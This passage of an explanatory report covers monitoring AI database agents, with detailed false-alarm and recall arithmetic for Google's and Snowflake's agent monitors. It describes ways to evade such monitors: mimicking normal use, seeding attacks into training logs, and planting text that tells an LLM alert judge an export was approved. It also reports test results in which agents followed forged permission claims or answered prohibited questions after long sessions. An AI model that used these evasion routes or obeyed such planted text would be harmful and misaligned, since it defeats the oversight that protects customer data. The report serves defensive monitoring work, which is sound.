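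Suppose the shop's usual task again uses 15,000 tokens and takes 20 seconds. At the end of the year, the finance department asks the agent to compare five years of returns for every product. This uses 60,000 tokens and takes 300 seconds, for a ratio of 15, based on time. An attacker asks the agent to keep searching for suspicious orders until none remain. This uses 120,000 tokens and takes 90 seconds, for a ratio of 8, based on tokens. The finance department's legitimate request therefore looks more suspicious than the attack, and an auditor might also have a legitimate reason to make the attacker's request.

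The ratio worked in the experiment because the researchers knew which runs were harmless and could compare each payload with a harmless run on the same database. A monitor has to choose which run to use for comparison. If it compared the finance request with last year's version, the ratio might be close to 1. But it would need a record of rare tasks to do this, and an attacker could describe his request as one of them.

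Run time and token counts are probably more useful for limiting the damage than for identifying the attacker. The shop could cancel any query after two minutes and ask the user for approval once a task exceeds its token limit. This would also interrupt the finance report, so someone would have to approve exceptions. The shop would also need total limits for each user, because an attacker could send a hundred requests that each use only slightly more resources than normal.

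### Imitating normal behaviour

An attacker who knows what a monitor treats as normal can shape an attack to match. Security researchers call this mimicry, a term from early-2000s work on monitors that learned a program's usual sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system). Mimicry takes less effort against an agent. An attacker who plants a stored prompt injection doesn't need to know how the agent usually writes SQL, because the agent writes the query in its own style and sends it from its own server.

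Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes an audit log in which a compromised agent appears to perform routine operations. It argues that much existing detection relies on signs such as new processes or files, and that attacks through agents make those signs less reliable. Trend Micro sells security products, so it has an interest in making the threat sound serious, but the Supabase demonstration supports its argument, since three of the four statements were ordinary reads.

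An attacker who mimics normal use can steal data only slowly. Suppose a support employee normally looks up 40 customers a day and adds four more for his own purposes. The 10% increase would probably not raise an alert, and in a year of 250 working days he could copy the details of 1,000 customers. Copying twelve million at that rate would take 12,000 years. A tighter baseline therefore reduces how much an imitator can steal, even if it never detects him.

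The shop could also check something the employee doesn't control, such as whether each customer he looks up has an open support ticket. This would expose the four extra lookups, but also flag him when he helps a customer who phoned before anyone opened a ticket. Adding more such checks makes imitation harder but causes more false alarms. If three independent checks each flag 2% of harmless queries, and any one of them can raise an alert, the combined false-positive rate is 5.9%. For the 9,950 harmless queries in the earlier example, that means about 585 false alarms instead of the 199 from a single check.

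### Attacks in the training log

An attack can evade a monitor without imitating normal behaviour if the monitor has already learned the attack as normal. Kamra and colleagues assumed that their training log contained no attacks. They mention the standard precaution of removing outliers before training, but concede that it is not guaranteed to remove every malicious query, and they did not use it in their experiments. Their system also adds each query it accepts to the profile, so an undetected attack makes the next one look more normal.

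How much damage this causes depends on the detector. The system that Costante and colleagues built can treat any value seen in training as normal, in which case one malicious query in the training log is enough to hide later ones that share its values. A naive Bayes profile is harder to corrupt. In the earlier example with 800 support queries and 200 marketing queries, the training log would need another 161 exports of the contact list from a support login before the classifier, without smoothing, attributed the same export to support. Those exports would then make up about 17% of support's queries, and an administrator who reviewed the log should notice them.

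Removing outliers can also cause false alarms. Marketing's quarterly export may be the most unusual query in the log, and if the shop removes it, the next export will trigger an alarm. The shop could also hold new queries for a few weeks before adding them to the profile, so that investigators have time to find an attack. But the profile would then adapt more slowly to drift, and each new version of the agent would cause false alarms for longer.

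### Text aimed at a model that judges alerts

Some monitors use a language model to decide whether an alert is serious. An attacker can target this model with a prompt injection, as with the Lisbon group's guard. For example, the attacker could write in a delivery note that the security team had approved an export. The model may then dismiss a correct alert.

Wang and colleagues tested how agents, though not models that judge alerts, respond to similar claims. Planted text that falsely claimed wider access rights worked in 24% to 56% of tests on the open-source agents and never on the commercial ones. On DB-GPT, it never worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but worked in 16% of tests with GPT-5.2. Forged policy documents worked more often, in 28% to 44% of tests on DB-GPT, depending on the model, and in 80% on Databricks. A model that judges alerts should therefore not rely on documents in the session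 to determine who may see which data.

The safest source for such facts is the access control system, which can confirm the user's identity and permissions without reading the attacker's text. Hiding free text from the model would protect it from the delivery note, but it would also remove innocent explanations, as with the Slack ticket. The user may also be the attacker, in which case the request itself can't be trusted. A second model that reviews the first one's decisions adds little protection if it reads the same text.

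The shop could let the model raise the priority of any alert but not dismiss one that comes from a fixed rule. An attacker could then no longer get around the ban on deleting rows by persuading the model to dismiss the alert. But analysts would have to review every fixed-rule alert, including false ones that the model could have dismissed.

Long sessions may cause a further problem. Wang and colleagues found that after many harmless requests, agents sometimes answered questions their policy prohibited. This tactic worked in 12% to 44% of tests on DB-GPT, depending on the model. A model that reads a long trace might similarly stop following its instructions. Giving it shorter extracts and repeating the instructions each time would reduce that risk, but might put the two salary queries in different extracts.

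## False alarms at Google's and Snowflake's agent monitors

Google and Snowflake have each built a monitor that uses a language model to judge what agents have done, and Snowflake has published figures on how many of its alerts were false. In both monitors, a screen that takes little compute checks every trace, and a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers) examines only the traces the screen flags. Both monitors read the tool calls through which an agent sends its database queries, though neither is specific to databases.

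### A cheap screen and a careful reviewer

The main reason for the division is cost. Suppose a company's agents produce 18,000 traces a day, and a careful review costs 50 times as much as a quick screen. Reviewing every trace would cost as much as 900,000 screens. Screening every trace and reviewing only the 5% that the screen flags would cost as much as 63,000 screens (18,000 for the screening and 45,000 for the reviews), or 7% of the cost of reviewing everything.

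The false-positive rates of the two stages multiply, and so does their recall. If the screen flags 5% of harmless traces and the reviewer upholds 2% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. If each stage catches 95% of the attacks it receives, together they catch 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Adding a reviewer reduces false alarms but cannot increase recall. A developer has to measure the reviewer's 2% on harmless traces that the screen has flagged, because these look most like attacks and the reviewer would probably do better on a random sample.

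An attack that passes the screen never reaches the reasoning model. Google's screen uses statistics and small machine-learning models to find outliers, while Snowflake's uses a lightweight language model to read the trace. The Supabase attack took four statements and the salary calculation took two, so a screen that measured only volume would probably pass both. A language model that reads the text is more likely to detect that the developer never asked for the secret keys, but it also reads the attacker's instructions and may follow them.

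### Google's example of a copied catalogue

Google's product, Agent Anomaly Detection, was in private preview in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* explains it with an inventory agent that has a tool called `list_inventory`. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly with different starting points until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. If the tool sent SQL to the shop's database, the calls might begin like this:

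```sql
SELECT * FROM products ORDER BY id LIMIT 100 OFFSET 0;
SELECT * FROM products ORDER BY id LIMIT 100 OFFSET 100;
SELECT * FROM products ORDER BY id LIMIT 100 OFFSET 200;
```

`OFFSET` skips a given number of rows, so an agent can read a catalogue of 12,000 products in 120 queries of 100 rows each. The queries share one template, and each returns less than 1% of the table. A monitor that matched templates would accept them, and DBSAFE would class each result as small.

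Google's screen flags the session because it contains many repeated calls. The reasoning model then reads the whole exchange and identifies systematic bulk copying (scraping). A further layer can examine individual tool calls and their parameters if needed. The monitor reports "resource exhaustion" with critical severity and 95% probability. It recommends limiting or blocking the tool for that user, requiring authorisation for bulk access, and alerting on large offsets.

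The agent may not have broken any explicit policy. An employee preparing for the annual stocktake could lead the agent to make the same calls, and if the shop already shows its products on its website, copying the catalogue does little harm. The same pattern on the `customers` table would be a serious theft. The severity of a finding should therefore depend on what the table contains as well as on how the agent reads it.

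The 95% is probably the finding's confidence score, which Google Cloud's developer documentation defines as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. An anomaly may be harmless, so a score of 95% does not mean a 95% chance of theft. The score is accurate only if about 95 of every 100 findings with that score are true anomalies. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* reports no test of this, and no recall or false-positive rate.

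According to the same overview, the service also looks for endless loops and repeated retries, so it could raise false alarms about data agents that routinely retry failed SQL. It covers only agents that run on Google's own platform, use its Python toolkit and keep their logs in the US. Other agents do not appear in its list, so the shop could not use that list to check that it was monitoring all its agents. Analysis of a listed agent starts only after someone enables it, and the logs must contain the full prompts and responses, including any customer data.

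Because the service reads the agent's traces, it would miss a thief who used the agent's database password from another computer. Google has a separate service that could help. Its *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes detectors that analyse audit logs, including those of Google's databases BigQuery and Cloud SQL.

Agent Anomaly Detection shows little sign of having changed since September. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) have no entry on it between 24 June and 21 October, and Google Cloud's entries for 6 to 23 November don't mention it either. Google could still have changed a private preview without a public note. A Google engineer, Achuth Narayan Rajagopal, told readers of Help Net Security that the company was working on detectors that customers could write in plain language and test on past traffic. Such a test would help customers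 count false alarms, but it would be much less useful for measuring recall, because past traffic contains few known attacks.

### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

By mid-October 2026, Snowflake had published two accounts of its monitor. Their figures come from different groups of sessions and perhaps different versions of the software. The account online on 13 October describes a detector for people who use agents for cyber misuse, and warns that it is not a general detector of agents that exceed their instructions. The account online on 14 October covers cyber misuse, agents that exceed their instructions, biological threats and breaches of company policy.

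For the account of 13 October, Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in the company's internal data:

| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision on these sessions was 3.4%. It would rise to 8.0% if every candidate and every unresolved session turned out to be real. Some confirmed cases were attempts that other controls had blocked, so a correct alert did not always mean that harm had occurred.

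The authorised work that looked dangerous included defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, analysis of usage data, and code for optimisation. A permission check is a good example for databases. Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent why a report has stopped working. The agent might run this:

```sql
SELECT table_name, privilege_type
FROM information_schema.role_table_grants
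WHERE grantee = 'support_agent';
```

The query lists which tables the agent's login may read or change. An intruder would run it to find out what they could steal. If the report had failed because of a missing permission, the agent might try several tables and get several permission errors, which would look even more like an intrusion.

Snowflake concluded that neither the mechanics of an action nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. The reviewers based their verdicts on the original request, the agent's actions, evidence of authorisation and the outcome. Any rule that blocks an agent whenever a model's stated probability exceeds a threshold therefore calls for caution.

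Snowflake does not present the figures as the detector's accuracy in production. The detector had selected the sessions, the reviewers applied a conservative standard, and 26 cases remained open. The selection also means that the table cannot include attacks the detector missed.

Before a model reads a trace, Snowflake's software redacts sensitive data and replaces identities with aliases that last for one session. This protects employees. But Snowflake also evaluates findings by session, so the monitor would probably miss the salary calculation if the two questions came on different days.

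If the classifier returns nothing or malformed output, the system records a failure. If it counted such sessions as harmless, an attacker could avoid detection by planting text that made the classifier fail.

### Snowflake's trials and daily traffic

The 14 October account reports on three other sets of traces. Snowflake tested the monitor on security staff whose job is to attack systems and on a control group of engineers. The account also gives a figure from daily use inside the company.

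| Group | Traces or sessions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security testers | About 6,000 in three weeks | Possible risks for every user, but no alerts once the monitor considered their authorised scope |
| Engineers | About 12,000 | Three users flagged, one case confirmed |
| Daily use | About 18,000 a day | Less than 0.2% flagged |

In the confirmed case, an agent terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two users were doing ordinary software development that resembled network enumeration (listing the computers and services on a network). Neither account describes a confirmed theft through database queries, so these results are only indirect evidence about the attacks in the earlier sections.

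One of the three flags in the engineering trial was correct, a much higher share than the 21 out of 610 in the earlier review, but three flags are too few to estimate precision. The trial also counted users, while the review counted sessions, and one user may have produced hundreds of traces. Snowflake does not give the number of engineers, so the share wrongly flagged is unknown. Two people would be 1% of 200 engineers but 0.2% of 1,000.

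Snowflake looked for missed cases by having three reasoning models independently review every trace, including those the monitor had judged harmless. People then examined the traces on which the models disagreed. This is a sensible check, but Snowflake does not report how many missed cases it found. If all three models made the same mistake, as could easily happen with an attack that misled them all, no person would have seen the trace.

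### Two attacks in 18,000 traces

Suppose that two of the 18,000 daily traces are attacks. The number is invented, but it is close to the one confirmed case in 12,000 engineering traces. Suppose also that a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which would be good results by the standards of the systems in this field. On an average day it would raise:

- 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 true alerts
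- 0.01 × 17,998 = 180 false alerts

Precision is therefore 1.8 / 181.8, or about 1%, which means an analyst dismisses about a hundred harmless traces for each attack detected. If each false alert takes five minutes to dismiss, this takes 15 hours of analyst time a day. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 1.1%.

To find the false-positive rate at which half the alerts would be real, let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Precision is:

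*r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

This equals one half when the two terms in the bottom line are equal, which gives:

*f* = *r* × *b* / (1 − *b*) = 1.8 / 17,998 ≈ 0.0001

The monitor could wrongly flag only one harmless trace in 10,000, a rate of 0.01%. Costante and colleagues cited the same rate as the point at which network monitors become usable in practice. The table shows how precision changes with the false-positive rate if recall stays at 90%:

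| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1.8 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.18 | 91% |

A two-stage monitor could reach a false alarm rate of 0.01% if the screen flagged 1% of harmless traces and the reviewer upheld 1% of those flags. The second condition is hard to meet because the reviewer would have to dismiss 99% of the harmless traces that looked suspicious enough to be flagged.

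### What a flag rate leaves out

A flag rate of less than 0.2% means that Snowflake's monitor flags fewer than 36 of the 18,000 daily traces. It is not a false-positive rate, because some of those traces may be real attacks, and it is not recall, because it does not depend on how many attacks there were. Three very different monitors could each flag 36 traces a day:

| | Attacks | Attacks flagged | Harmless traces flagged | False-positive rate | Recall |
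|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 2 | 2 | 34 | 0.19% | 100% |
| Monitor B | 2 | 0 | 36 | 0.20% | 0% |
| Monitor C | 72 | 36 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

The flag rate does limit the false-positive rate, which cannot be much above 0.2% if nearly all traces are harmless. That is lower than for most of the detectors described so far. But even monitor A, which catches every attack, raises 17 false alarms for each real one. Snowflake's figures do not give a reliable estimate of how many real cases it finds each day. Applying the 3.4% precision of the 610 sessions to the 36 daily flags gives about one, but the two figures may come from different versions of the detector. Snowflake also does not specify whether the 36 are traces that the screen flagged or alerts that remained after the deeper review.

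Accuracy is no more informative. The account of 13 October mentions 98.2% accuracy from fast models as part of Snowflake's plans, but doesn't describe the data. A monitor with that accuracy would make 324 mistakes a day if it checked 18,000 traces daily.

Recall is the hardest figure to obtain. The company could have people review a random sample of unflagged traces, but if attacks are rare, the sample has to be very large. A common rule in statistics is that if a sample of *n* traces contains no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean traces, up to 1% of unflagged traces could still be attacks, which would be 180 a day. To show that the monitor misses fewer than two a day, reviewers would have to read about 27,000 traces and find no attacks.

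Planting known attacks in the traffic and counting how many trigger alerts is more practical. A company that planted 100 attacks would get a usable estimate of recall, but only for the kinds of attack it planted.

Both of Snowflake's accounts describe tests on its own staff, and Snowflake plans to offer the monitor to customers. Another company's results could be better or worse. The shop's support agent mostly looks up orders, so its normal work should look less dangerous than that of engineers who test security. But the shop may have poorer records of who is allowed to do what, which the deeper review depends on. Drift could also raise the false-positive rate after each new version of an agent.

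### When permission excuses too much

The trial with security testers shows how much authorisation data can help. A tester who breaks into a system with permission takes the same steps as an intruder, so the steps alone can't distinguish the two. Snowflake's monitor gives the reasoning model each person's role in the organisation and the scope of their authorisation. With this information, it dismissed every potential risk in about 6,000 sessions.

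That result could mean that every tester stayed within the permitted scope and the monitor correctly classified their activity, or that the monitor had become so lenient towards testers that it would have missed any violation. Planted sessions in which a tester exceeded the scope would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Snowflake does not report using any.

Suppose the shop hires a tester to attack its support agent from 1 to 5 June, on a copy of the database that contains invented customers. If the monitor's record lists her only as a security tester, it may also fail to flag her when she reads the real customers' table or continues on 10 June. If the record lists the permitted database, actions and dates, the monitor can flag both. A record this specific takes more work to maintain and causes false alarms when it is out of date. If the shop extends the test by a week and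 nobody updates the record, every session in that week looks unauthorised.

Even a precise record of permissions does not show whether someone is using them for a proper purpose. The support employee who looks up four extra customers a day has permission for every lookup. In the Supabase demonstration, the developer had permission to read `integration_tokens`, so telling the reviewer about the developer's role might have made it more likely to dismiss a correct alert.

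The reviewer therefore needs to check the request separately from the permissions. Snowflake plans something similar. Before escalating a case, it wants evidence of who owns the activity, what they are allowed to do, what they asked for and what happened. For the stocktake, this would mean checking that the employee is allowed to export the product list and that he asked for all of it. A dishonest employee can still make a false request, but this leaves a record that an investigator can check.

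### Alerting, pausing or blocking

When the monitor flags something, a company can alert an analyst while the agent continues, pause the agent until someone approves the next step, or block the step. The best choice depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed anomaly would do.

| Response | If the alert is false | If the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | An analyst loses a few minutes | The attack may finish before anyone reads the alert |
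| Pause | The user waits for approval | The attack stops if the reviewer recognises it |
| Block | The user's task may fail | The step causes no harm, but the attacker can try again |

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *H* the harm that blocking would prevent, and *F* the cost of interrupting legitimate work. Blocking is worthwhile on average if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If 1% of alerts are real, blocking every flagged session makes sense only if the harm from a real case is more than 99 times as bad as interrupting a legitimate session. In Snowflake's review, there were about 27 authorised sessions for each confirmed case, so blocking them all would have made sense only if stopping one real case was worth interrupting 27 legitimate sessions. It probably would be worth it to stop the theft of a customer database, but it would not be worth it to stop the copying of a public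 product list.

Google's monitor works outside the live path, so it does not slow the request it is analysing. Help Net Security describes how a developer can add code that checks the monitor's findings and blocks later tool calls when a finding's severity and probability exceed chosen limits. In the catalogue example, blocking calls after the 60th query would protect half the products, but in the Supabase attack, a finding after the `INSERT` would be too late.

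Preventing a single harmful query requires checking it before it runs. Google Cloud has a separate feature that does this, semantic governance policies, which was in public preview from June 2026. It compares each proposed tool call with the user's intent and with business rules written in plain English. Its dry-run mode records the verdicts without enforcing them. The shop could use this mode for a month and count how many legitimate calls the policies would have blocked.

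The count matters because each call checked is another chance for a mistake. The Berkeley experiment averaged 12.67 queries per task. If mistakes were independent, a check that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless queries would interrupt about 12% of tasks at that average, and one that wrongly blocked 0.1% would interrupt about 1.3% of tasks.

The shop can respond differently to different queries. It could block any attempt by the support agent to delete rows, since the agent never has a legitimate reason to do so and false alarms should be rare. It could pause a large export of customer data until a manager approves it, because a ten-minute delay does little harm compared with a leak. For an unusual but small read, an alert is probably enough. A pause should take effect before the query starts, because a half-finished change can lock rows that other employees need.
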